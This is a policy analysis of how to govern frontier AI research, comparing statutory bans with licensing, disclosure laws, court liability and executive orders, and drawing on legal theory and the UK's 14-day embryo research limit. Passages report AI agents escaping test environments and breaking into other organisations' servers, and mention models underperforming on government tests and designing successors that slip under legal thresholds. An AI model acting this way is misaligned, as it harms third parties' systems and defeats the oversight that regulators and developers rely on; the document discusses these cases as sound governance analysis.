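# Fixed legal limits and licensing for frontier AI research, compared with court rulings and executive guidance

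## The four ways of governing AI research, and how to compare them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and governments have argued since 2023 over how far the law should control that work. In September 2026 legislators in Washington and London introduced bills that would forbid anyone to develop artificial superintelligence (ASI). The bills define ASI differently, but very roughly it is a system that outperforms people at most mental work, or one that public authorities could no longer control. Neither bill had become law by December 2026. Other legislators would rather make companies publish their safety plans and submit to audits. Governments can also leave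 disputes to judges, or let presidents and ministers act through orders and voluntary agreements, as the United States federal government has mostly done.

### The work that these laws would govern

Frontier AI changes every few months, so a law needs a test for which systems it covers rather than a list of names. One kind of test is a capability threshold, based on what a system can do. Under President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". The other kind measures the computing that went into the system. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine state, international and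 company frameworks. It finds that American bills often combine a high computing threshold with one for cost or revenue, while the European Union sets its computing threshold lower and lets officials designate smaller models too.

During training, a developer's computers adjust a model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually counted in FLOPs, or floating-point operations. It differs from operations per second, which measures a machine's speed. Under the House version of the American bill, an advanced AI system is generally one that took at least 10^25 operations to train, as The Standard reported in *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. A computer performing 10^18 operations per second would need about 116 days to reach that total. Legislators like this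 kind of threshold because a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, when there is no finished system to test. The drawback is that training compute is only a rough guide to what the finished system can do.

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do a substantial part of the research that produces better AI systems. People also call it recursive self-improvement when each system helps build a stronger successor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could barely write a coherent line of code four years earlier and now write most of the code at major AI companies. Research involves more than writing code, and nobody knows how much faster the rest will go. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed in July by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, calls the acceleration hard to predict but warns of a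 real risk that it will outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It is also unclear what counts as automated research. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether it includes an engineer using a coding agent (an AI program that writes and runs code) to improve a model's training process, or an agent running the experiments and selecting the best results. Lorica describes himself as wary of new regulation, but anyone who drafts a ban will have to decide which of these uses it covers.

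### What made the question urgent in 2026

In the summer of 2026 several developers disclosed that their own AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers. In July OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step instruction) escaped an isolated test environment and ran their own code on 41 production servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner that left the models with internet access, not to a deliberate escape. Meta disclosed a similar case. Meanwhile the developers began to ask for slower progress.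 Amodei did so on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), though in 2023 he had thought slowing down made little sense, and Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, recorded support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Trump dismissed the calls two days later, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. MeriTalk reported that the office of Senator Bernie Sanders, who introduced the American bill in the Senate, cited the break-ins as a reason for it. The British bill followed the same events.

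According to Axios, the break-ins happened during testing before deployment, so a law that controlled only the release of models would have applied too late to prevent them. Limits on research cover training, experiments and the use of AI inside the laboratory, while limits on release and use apply once a developer offers the system to somebody else. Under Executive Order 14409, which concerns release, a developer may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has proposed limits on research. One option in its *How to pace the US frontier* would let companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Companies could still sell their newest model at once, so the public would probably have it before the company's own researchers could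 use it for their work. Some bills cover both research and release. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's survey *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

### Rules, licences and the people who make them

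Traffic law has familiar examples of most of the legal terms used here. A bright-line rule is a legal limit precise enough to apply with almost no judgement, such as a speed limit of 30 miles an hour. A standard leaves the judgement to whoever applies it, as with the British offence of driving without due care and attention. Bright-line rules can be over-inclusive, prohibiting conduct that poses little risk, such as driving at 33 on an empty road at dawn. They can also be under-inclusive, permitting dangerous conduct, such as driving at 29 past a school in fog.

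A licence, such as a driving licence, is permission from a public body to do something that would otherwise be unlawful, usually with conditions and an end date. A standing regulator is a permanent public body with its own staff and powers to license, inspect and sanction. One example is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies airliners in the United States and can ground them.

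Primary legislation is a statute that only the legislature can pass or change, such as Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988. Delegated rules are binding rules that a minister or agency makes under a power in a statute. British ministers wrote the detailed rules on seat belts this way. Executive guidance covers the orders, policies, funding conditions and voluntary frameworks that a government issues without new legislation. The Highway Code's advice to keep a two-second gap behind the car in front is guidance, and a driver does not commit an offence merely by ignoring it. An American executive order has more force because it binds the president's own agencies, but the president needs a power from the Constitution or Congress to bind a private company.

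How exact a rule is is a separate question from who makes it. The 10^25 figure in the House bill is a bright line in primary legislation, but the secretary of a new department would adjust it every year, and each adjustment would be a delegated rule.

### The four routes

Under a statutory ban with licensing, the legislature sets a limit that nobody may exceed and a regulator licenses work within it. The United Kingdom has governed embryo research this way since 1990, with a 14-day limit on growing embryos in the laboratory. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is similar. It would permanently ban ASI and pause advanced development, and after the pause developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The British bill,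 which Alex Sobel MP introduced, pairs its ban with monitoring and restriction of "precursors", the resources and inputs that could contribute to ASI.

A statute can instead require disclosure and audits without forbidding any research, so the developer still decides whether to train a model. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam in *United States*. CSIS found the same four duties in nearly every framework it compared: write a safety plan, publish it, assess the model's risks, and take measures against them.

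Courts can govern research without a new statute. When an injured company sues a developer, or a developer challenges an official's order, a judge applies existing law, and the ruling guides later cases. Nobody has to foresee the technology, but a court cannot act until somebody brings a dispute, and by then the harm has often happened. Legislators can expand the courts' role by creating new rights to sue. Crowell & Moring list two bills that would do this for hacking by AI agents, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act.

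The executive route is the quickest to set up. Participation under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary for developers, and section 3(c) rules out reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing. The likely gap, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is that a major developer may decline to take part. The same administration has also used much more forceful measures. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Ramzanali and Lenhart's *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026) recounts that officials lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. This can be called de facto licensing,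 in which a government controls releases through pressure or nominally voluntary review, without a licensing statute.

A ban and a licence are separate choices, although the best-known bill contains both. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed licensing AI companies without making a ban on superintelligence central. Under her National AI Charter Act, an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress to operate, and a smaller one would need a charter from a new federal authority. The charters, modelled on those of national banks, would come up for renewal every ten years. The proposal is a framework and not yet a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A law can also ban something without licensing it. Many countries, for example, forbid drivers to hold a phone at the wheel and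 issue no permits to do so. California's disclosure law contains neither a ban nor a licence. Under another bill, the FRONTIER Act, the government would license the organisations that audit AI companies, but not the companies themselves.

Hassabis has suggested what looks like a fifth route, an industry body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American securities brokers police themselves. Ramzanali and Lenhart answer that FINRA works only because the Securities and Exchange Commission approves and oversees what it does, and because nearly a century of securities law supports it. If they are right, an industry body for AI would also need a statute and a permanent regulator.

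### Six tests

No route is likely to do well on all six tests below. For example, a number in a statute lets a researcher know her legal position exactly, but it is slow to correct when the technology changes.

1. Does the route stop what it aims at? Under-inclusion is a failure here, and so is a well-drawn rule that nobody enforces. It also matters how much risk the route tolerates when it works as intended. The AI Futures Project gave as an example a ceiling of 1 per cent existential risk per company per month, and itself pointed out that the FAA's bound for a catastrophic failure in an aircraft is one in a billion per flight-hour.

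2. Can people tell in advance what is lawful? Lorica's questions about coding agents are questions of this sort. They weigh more when the penalty is heavy, and under the Sanders–Casar bill some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

3. What does it cost permitted research? Over-inclusion is part of the cost, along with delay and paperwork. The AI Futures Project expects most AI research to mix work on safety with work on capabilities, in which case a limit on the second will also slow the first. There are lost benefits to count as well: Amodei, who wants slower progress, thinks that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

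4. Who can change it, and how fast? Only a legislature can amend a statute, while a president can cancel an order in a day. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 lasted until 20 January 2025, when Trump rescinded it on returning to office. Speed is useful when the technology has moved on, and it also means that a protection can vanish overnight.

5. Can those it governs evade it or capture it? Evasion might mean training a model to underperform on the government's tests, though the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect that. Capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. The same group expects companies to lean on whoever assesses their risks. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe a draft bill that Anthropic shared privately with lawmakers, under which companies could have paid the evaluators who check their models; after the draft leaked, Anthropic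 promised to rewrite parts of it.

6. Do people accept it as legitimate? This depends partly on who took the decision and whether they took it in the open. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite two legal scholars, Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who regard "presidential regulation" as less transparent, less accountable and less stable than statutes or ordinary agency rules. Even-handedness counts too. A slowdown based on computing power would apply to every frontier company equally, the AI Futures Project argues, whereas a regime of risk assessments, which call for judgement, is more exposed to a government that wants to punish a company it dislikes.

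## Legal and economic theory: when a fixed rule beats case-by-case judgement

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treated the choice between a rule and a standard as a question of when to work out where a legal limit should lie. A lawmaker does this for a rule before anyone acts, while a judge or official applying a standard does it afterwards, and only for the conduct in dispute. Suppose a government wants to stop factories from dumping dangerous chemicals. It can pay scientists to study thousands of compounds and publish a list, or it can forbid "unreasonably dangerous" dumping and let a court study a compound when somebody dumps it. The list costs far more to draw up, but it lets a factory manager look up a compound in a minute instead of paying a lawyer and a chemist to guess what a court would decide.

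Whether a fixed rule or case-by-case judgement costs less therefore depends on how often the conduct occurs. Millions of drivers apply a speed limit every day, so it is worth fixing the number once. If the conduct is rare, most of the drafting effort goes on cases that never arise. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to comply with the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires, which favours rules.

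### The break-even sum

A short formula captures the argument about cost. Let F_r and F_s be the costs of drafting the rule and the standard, and let c_r and c_s be the cost of each decision under them. After n decisions the rule has cost F_r + n × c_r in total, and the standard F_s + n × c_s. The two totals are equal at

n* = (F_r − F_s) / (c_s − c_r)

and beyond that number of decisions the rule is cheaper. As an example with invented figures, let the rule cost $10 million to draft and the standard $1 million, and let each decision cost $0.05 million under the rule and $0.5 million under the standard. The break-even is then 9 / 0.45, or 20 decisions.

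| Decisions | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | $10.4 million | $5 million |
| 16 | $10.8 million | $9 million |
| 20 | $11 million | $11 million |
| 40 | $12 million | $21 million |

A rule that lasted forever would eventually reach the 20 decisions it needs to break even. At eight decisions a year, that would take two and a half years. If the technology changes so fast that the lawmaker has to rewrite the rule every two years, each version serves only 16 decisions, and the standard is cheaper by $1.8 million. The gap grows with the second version, because the rule needs another $10 million of drafting and the standard may need none.

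Eight decisions a year is plausible if a decision means clearing one major training run. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, puts the number of American firms working at the frontier at only five to ten. Eight is much too low if the law reaches individual experiments, because Kaplow counts the costs of everyone who has to work out what the law requires, not only the cases that reach a court. An engineer who wonders whether her coding agent is doing automated AI research therefore counts as making a decision. If each such question cost $500 to answer under a standard and $50 under a rule, with the same drafting costs as before, the break-even would be 20,000 questions, or 2,500 for each of eight companies. So the same reasoning could favour a standard for large training runs and a fixed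 rule for everyday laboratory work.

### Mistakes at the line

The calculation so far leaves out the harm from deciding cases wrongly, which Sunstein (1995) discusses in *Problems with Rules*. A rule settles most cases before their details are known, so it will fit some of them badly. It covers some harmless conduct (over-inclusion) and misses some harmful conduct (under-inclusion).

California's 2024 bill SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, is an example of under-inclusion. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, at about the same time that OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by using more computing power on each question. Its smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered it. The bill also risked over-inclusion,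 because computing gets cheaper and ordinary firms would in time have been able to afford 10^26 operations. To deal with that, its sponsors added a second condition, that training must have cost at least $100 million.

The formula can include errors as a further cost per decision. If the rule's mistakes cost $0.2 million more per decision than the standard's, again an invented figure, the rule saves only $0.25 million per decision and the break-even point rises from 20 decisions to 36. If they cost $0.45 million more, the rule never breaks even.

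Not all of these errors are inherent in rules. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates how finely a law distinguishes between kinds of conduct from when the law's content is decided. A tax code is made up of rules but is extremely detailed, while a hurried judge can apply a standard crudely. Over-inclusion often comes from a rule's simplicity, in which case the lawmaker can reduce it by adding exceptions. But exceptions cost money to draft, and the more closely they follow present technology, the sooner they go out of date.

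Sunstein also suggests rules that give people entitlements and leave the outcome to them. For AI, this might be a national ceiling on training compute with permits that companies could trade, so the government would not have to decide which training runs deserved the computing power. Permits would not stop an individual run that was dangerous in itself. Another of his suggestions is to let officials and citizens soften rules openly, for example through waivers. Waivers help researchers whose harmless work exceeds a limit, but they also reopen the argument that the limit was meant to settle, and companies with good lawyers will ask for them.

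### Liability after harm, or control before it

Whether the state should act before or after harm is a separate question. Shavell (1983) compared liability with safety regulation in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984. Liability gives companies a reason to take care if they expect to pay for the harm they cause. Regulation requires that care directly, whether or not anything goes wrong. Four factors determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether the injurer would be sued, and what each system costs to run.

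The first factor mostly favours liability for a frontier developer. The company knows how it trained its model, what the tests found and which precautions would be cheap, while a regulator that knows less may demand the wrong ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan likewise describe a government short of technical expertise. But they also describe the nature of the dangerous properties a model might have as "murky and contested", so a developer can know far more than the government and still not know enough. A regulator can also pool what competing companies have learned, which none of them can do alone.

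For very large harms, however, companies' limited ability to pay favours fixed rules over liability. Suppose a company has assets of $100 billion and runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the company can lose no more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $1 billion, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on precautions. A start-up with assets of $1 billion would have reason to spend only $10 million on the same risk. Insurance helps only up to the limit of the policy. Companies can also reduce the assets they expose to liability. In 1990, when it became clear that the US Oil Pollution Act would in effect remove the dollar limits on liability for spills, at least one oil company began transferring legal ownership of some of its cargoes to another company. An AI company could try something similar by putting its riskiest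 training runs in a thinly funded subsidiary. The problem disappears for harms a company can pay for in full. SB 1047 defined critical harm as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and the largest developers could pay $500 million.

The chance of a lawsuit depends on the accident. Hugging Face could find out whose agents had entered its servers, so liability has some effect in a case like that. It has much less effect if a terrorist builds a biological weapon with advice from several models, one of which he runs on his own computer, because the victims would have to show which model made the difference. If only half of those harmed can bring a successful claim, the company's expected payment falls by half, and any shortfall in its assets reduces it further. No one could bring a claim after a catastrophe that destroyed the courts.

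Administrative cost slightly favours liability. A court looks at a company's precautions only after something has gone wrong, while an inspector has to look every year. Shavell's *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* derives this saving in a simple formal model and adds that courts can therefore afford to examine conduct in more detail than regulators do. But with five to ten companies to inspect, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on a frontier system, the inspectors' salaries would be small by comparison.

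For catastrophic risks, then, two of the factors strongly favour control in advance, and the other two count against it less heavily. Shavell similarly thought that the state should directly constrain, in important ways, activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment, though he did not think regulation should replace liability. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that each falls short when used alone, because regulators lack knowledge and injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay. In the model, using both is generally better. Regulation sets a minimum, and liability gives companies a reason to do more where they know of a danger that the regulator has missed.

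This is a reason to act before harm occurs, but not a reason to prefer a bright line, because a regulator can also apply a standard in advance, for instance by refusing a licence to a developer whose precautions it considers unreasonable. SB 1047 combined these approaches. It used a numerical threshold to decide which models it covered, required safety plans before any accident, and imposed a duty of reasonable care that the attorney general could enforce by seeking damages afterwards.

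### Why an arbitrary line can hold

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied bargaining and war, gave a reason to value a line even when it fits the underlying risk rather badly. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if they had made no arrangement and could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon. They chose these because they expected the other person to do the same, not because the place or time was better in itself. Such a choice is now called a focal point or Schelling point.

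Schelling applied the idea to limits in war. The main armies of the Second World War did not use poison gas against each other on the battlefield. Enemies can recognise "no gas" as a limit without negotiating, whereas "a little gas" would have required them to agree on how much, where and against whom, and each side would have suspected the other of cheating. A conspicuous line works because everyone can see when someone crosses it and expects the others to treat the crossing as serious. People often defend the 14-day legal limit on embryo research in the same way.

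The alternative to such a line is a graded limit, which moves a little whenever there is a good reason to move it. Suppose a regulator approves any training run that uses up to 10 per cent more compute than the last one it approved. No single approval looks reckless, but after 25 of them the permitted amount is more than ten times the original. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh described several ways this happens. People may pay too little attention to small changes to organise against them. They also tend to assume that what the law permits is acceptable, so the first step weakens resistance to the second. A fixed line avoids this by making the first step past it as controversial as any later one.

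The risk of a slippery slope is often lower than this suggests. If a bad outcome would take five concessions and a regulator has an 80 per cent chance of making each one, the chance of all five is about 33 per cent. That may still be too high when the outcome is a catastrophe, but anyone who relies on the argument ought to explain why the regulator would make each concession. In AI, commercial pressure is an obvious possible reason. Bright lines also fail, and the armies that refrained from using gas still bombed each other's cities. Breaking a bright line may also remove whatever restraint it supported, because nobody has prepared a fallback limit.

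A compute threshold is a rather weak focal point. The number 10^25 is easier to remember than 1.7 × 10^25, but 10^26 is just as round and just as easy to defend, and legislators have used both. Sanders and Casar's House bill would make its number an even weaker focal point by having an official adjust it every year. Zero is a stronger focal point because no nearby number is as easy to defend. "No gas" set the limit at zero, and so would a ban on letting AI systems run any experiments on their own successors, provided people could agree on what counts as running an experiment.

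### From principles to rules, and from models to companies

Writers on AI governance have mostly favoured fixed limits less than Schelling's argument might suggest, largely because they think too little is known. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett et al., 2024) proposes deciding separately how specific each requirement should be and whether the legislature, a regulator or the developers should specify it. The paper applies this method to nine safety practices, including testing for dangerous capabilities, protecting model weights from theft and reporting vulnerabilities. It recommends starting with broad principles under close supervision while the regulator urgently builds expertise, then probably moving to rules as safety practices mature. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) similarly recommends that the United Kingdom have a "flexible, principles-based regulator"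 for the most advanced AI development.

Kaplow's analysis supports starting with principles and writing detailed rules later. Most of the cost of drafting a rule comes from finding out what it should require. If developers try several ways of securing their models' weights and one clearly works best, the regulator can write it into a rule for much less than it would have cost to discover it in advance. However, a principle such as "develop models safely" has little effect unless a competent regulator can tell a company that it has fallen short. Systems may also become dangerous before safety practices mature, in which case the rules would arrive too late.

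Ball and Ramakrishnan think legislators have been basing their thresholds on the wrong measure. Dean Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Both accept that laws need proxies, which are easy to measure and stand in for what matters. But they think training compute is a bad proxy and likely to get worse, partly because companies now get large gains from methods that use comparatively little of it. Training compute is also hard to count. Companies use existing models to generate training data for new ones, and it is unclear whether the computing power for that belongs in the total. When a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy, some of the work may count twice. A covered model might design a more efficient successor that falls below the threshold, and the law would have to say whether the successor is covered too. Different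 American states could answer these questions differently, and companies would have a reason to stay just under the threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company rather than individual models, an approach called entity-based regulation. The law would cover a developer if, for example, its yearly spending on AI research or computing power passed a set amount. The regulator could then look at everything the company does, including activities unrelated to a particular model's properties, such as guarding secret algorithms or watching for employees who might sabotage safety systems. American law already treats banks and insurers this way because their products change quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how strict the duties should be, so a disclosure law or a full licensing system could use the same trigger. Jayapal's proposed charters, which depend on a company's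 value, are also entity-based.

This deals with part of the problem in the break-even sum. The list of leading companies changes more slowly than the list of leading models, so a rule about companies should last longer and spread the work of drafting it over more decisions. It would also have covered o1-mini, because OpenAI was plainly a large developer whatever the size of its latest model. But a spending threshold is still a bright line based on a proxy, and it would miss a small company that found a much cheaper way to build a dangerous system. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that automated AI research could reduce the compute needed to train a powerful model. That would also reduce the money needed, which would weaken their own trigger.

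### Few developers, fast change and irreversible harm

Few companies work at the frontier, so a regulator would have few large decisions to make and could examine each major training run individually. On Kaplow's reasoning, that favours a standard. But having few companies also makes a fixed limit easier to sustain in Schelling's sense, because each can watch the others and would notice a breach.

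Kaplow's model and Schelling's account conflict more sharply over fast change. Kaplow's model treats an outdated rule as a waste of money, to be replaced or abandoned. In Schelling's account, people respect a line partly because they expect it to stay where it is, and every revision gives them a reason to expect another. A legislature that often moves a compute limit to keep it accurate therefore gives up some of the stability that makes people respect it, while a limit left fixed could stop matching the risk within a few years.

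Irreversible harm changes the calculation most. Suppose that a rule lowers the chance of a $100 billion accident by one in a thousand. Even if the rule governs only one decision, that is worth $100 million, ten times the hypothetical drafting cost used above, so how often the rule applies hardly matters. Standards also work less well here because courts refine them case by case, and nobody can rely on a series of catastrophes to learn from. Unlike a disaster, an overly strict ban can be undone, because a legislature can repeal it. But delay also causes irreversible harm. If Amodei is right that AI could cure most major diseases within a decade, some people would die waiting for the ban to end.

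These arguments strongly support controlling the most dangerous work before it happens, but they give weaker support for doing so with a number. Legislators want a number that is both exact and durable, which is hard to achieve for AI. A limit of 10^25 operations is exact, but it is tied to the technology of a particular period. A ban on systems that their makers cannot shut down would still make sense in twenty years, but it would be a standard rather than a fixed rule, because somebody would have to judge whether a given system fell under it.

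## The UK embryo research law, 1984 to 2026

The United Kingdom's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 prohibits growing a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Research within that limit needs a licence from a standing regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). The Act is the leading example of a statutory ban combined with licensing, but how useful it is to anyone drafting an AI law depends on why the limit has lasted.

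Embryo research became possible with in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British body that studies ethical questions in biology and medicine, describes the embryo's early development. Laboratories routinely keep embryos alive for up to a week in a nutrient fluid, a technique called culture. By then the embryo is a hollow ball of cells, and in a pregnancy it would start to burrow into the lining of the womb. At about 14 days a groove called the primitive streak appears. It marks the start of gastrulation, when a single layer of cells becomes three, each of which forms different organs.

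Before 1990 no British law prohibited any of this research. Jonathan Montgomery, a professor of health care law and former chair of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, recalls that the only regulation was voluntary and that some places did not even have a research ethics committee (introduction to the Council's *Discussions concerning the statutory time limit for maintaining human embryos in culture*, 2017). So Parliament was legislating for work that scientists were already doing, as it would be with frontier AI.

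### How the Warnock committee reached 14 days

The 14-day limit comes from a government committee of inquiry led by the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (Department of Health & Social Security, 1984), published in July 1984, recommended making it a crime to grow an embryo for longer than 14 days. An advisory board to the American health department had proposed the same limit in 1979. According to Chan (2018), in *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule*, both bodies wanted a compromise between people who believed that an embryo has the same moral status as any other human, so destroying one for research is always wrong, and people who saw a collection of cells that needed no special protection. The Warnock committee declined to decide whether an embryo is a person. It gave the embryo a "special status" and recommended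 allowing some research under strict controls.

The committee chose the primitive streak as the limit for research mainly because it saw the streak as the start of individual development, the point at which one definite individual exists. Members of Parliament later added that an embryo can still split into twins until the streak forms, so before then nobody can point to a single future person whom the research might wrong.

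Concern about pain may have been another reason for the 14-day limit. The nervous system begins to develop at about 17 days, so setting the limit a few days earlier would rule out any chance that the embryo could feel pain. Chan counts this among the committee's reasons, but Montgomery thinks the report discussed the argument without explicitly adopting it. Montgomery also points out that the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had suggested a limit of 17 days.

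Neither argument leads to a limit of exactly 14 days. The committee wanted a number because people can check one, whereas scientists looking for a primitive streak may disagree about whether it has appeared. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes Warnock's later explanation that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records". She admitted that the choice was partly arbitrary but denied that the committee had picked the number at random.

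The committee did not claim that an embryo acquires moral status on day 14. As Chan explains, the argument from individuation gives some assurance that no identifiable being exists before that point, but it does not show that one exists afterwards. Avoiding a claim about when moral status begins helped the limit pass. Montgomery observes that legislators can vote for the same line for different and even incompatible reasons, though he doubts they would accept a number with no reasoning behind it. Legislators who disagree about why advanced AI is dangerous could likewise agree on a limit, but they would still have to explain why they chose 10^25 operations rather than another figure.

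### What the 1990 Act forbids and allows

Parliament chose to permit embryo research under licence for a limited set of purposes, rather than ban it, and to forbid anyone to keep or use an embryo after the primitive streak appears. Because scientists could disagree about when that happens, the Act treats the streak as having appeared by the end of 14 days, counting from the day the process of creating the embryo began and excluding any time in storage. An embryo that a clinic froze at the end of day 5 and thawed two years later would therefore have nine days left. Although the limit is popularly called the 14-day rule, research would have to stop earlier if the streak appeared earlier, for example on day 13.

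Anyone who cultures an embryo past the limit faces up to ten years in prison, a fine or both. The Act also forbids researchers to transfer to a woman any embryo they have created or used in research. Storing or using an embryo of any age without a licence is unlawful, so embryos have some protection from the first day.

The limit also determines who decides what. Up to day 14, the HFEA weighs each project on its merits. After day 14, it cannot approve any project, however valuable, and only Parliament can change that. Judges have little say in where the limit falls. Montgomery expects them to fit new techniques into Parliament's scheme, as they did with cloned embryos in the Quintavalle case. When some members raised fears in the 1990 debates of experiments on beings that could feel, the limit let ministers answer that nobody was asking them to vote for research at so late a stage.

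Other parts of the law are easier to change. In 2001 regulations, which are delegated rules, extended the list of purposes for which the HFEA may license research. Parliament amended the Act itself in 2008 but kept the 14-day limit, which now also covers admixed embryos, which contain both human and animal material. Primary legislation therefore sets the number, regulations can change the purposes, and the HFEA handles individual experiments. The Sanders–Casar House bill would delegate the number as well.

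### Getting a research licence

A research team has to show the HFEA that its project serves at least one of eight purposes:

- increasing knowledge about serious disease
- developing treatments for serious disease
- increasing knowledge about the causes of other congenital conditions
- treating infertility
- increasing knowledge about the causes of miscarriage
- improving contraception
- detecting genetic abnormalities in embryos before implantation
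- increasing knowledge about how embryos develop

The last purpose on the list is broad enough to cover most experiments a biologist would want to do on an embryo. So the list probably excludes less research than its length suggests, and the other conditions matter more.

The team must have a specific aim and a clear point at which each experiment will end. It must also keep records that let an auditor check that no embryo went past the legal limit. A research ethics committee reviews the application, and the laboratory goes through the HFEA's licensing process.

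Next the team needs embryos, and most come from IVF patients who no longer want them for treatment. The law requires each donor to consent to a specific, named project, so researchers have to work with a fertility clinic that will recruit donors for them. Only 12 clinics do this, about a tenth of the total, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics. To create embryos from donated eggs and sperm, a team needs a specific licence and has to show an exceptional need that surplus embryos cannot meet. The Council's review of research published in the UK since 1990 found 121 studies that used donated embryos and only three that used embryos created for research. When an experiment reaches its endpoint, the team must destroy the embryos.

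In November 2025, 18 projects held licences to use live human embryos. With so few projects, the HFEA can study each one closely, and a regulator that licensed only the largest AI training runs could do the same. The number of licences does not measure how strict the HFEA is, because it leaves out the applications that the HFEA refused and those that researchers never made.

The HFEA has also licensed new methods without new legislation. It allowed the Francis Crick Institute in London to edit the genes of human embryos with CRISPR-Cas9. The HFEA's *The regulation of scientific developments* describes this as the first such work outside China. The Act limits how long an embryo may grow and why scientists may study it, but it does not list permitted research tools, so gene editing fitted into the existing scheme.

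The consent rule may have held research back more than the 14-day limit did. Patients donated about 17,000 embryos to research in 2004 and only 675 in 2019. One busy laboratory can use around 300 a year, so the 2019 donations would have supplied about two. Suggested reasons for the fall include the need for consent to named projects and scientists' switch to stem cells. The number of published studies nevertheless rose over the same period, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics has not found a clear explanation.

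### Why the limit held

For the first 26 years of the 14-day limit, until 2016, scientists could keep embryos alive for only about seven days. The limit therefore stopped no experiments, and nobody had a strong reason to break it or lobby against it. Its survival until 2016 is weak evidence that a fixed legal limit can withstand pressure.

That changed in 2016, when two groups of scientists reported growing embryos past the stage at which they would normally implant in the womb. Both groups obeyed the rule. By Chan's account, they ended their experiments at 13 or 14 days and cited the internationally recognised limit as the reason. The Nuffield Council puts the longest cultures at 12 to 13 days.

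The decade since has been a better test, though still not a severe one. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics looked worldwide for studies that had cultured a human embryo past day 14 and found none. This cannot prove that everybody has complied, because a scientist who had committed a serious crime would be unlikely to publish the evidence. But the Council also found no such studies in countries that may allow longer culture. The international guideline may restrain researchers there, or the work may still be too difficult. The embryos in the longest experiments grew without any tissue from a womb and did not develop entirely normally. In a 2026 briefing, however, the Council reported that laboratories now destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it, not because the technology fails.

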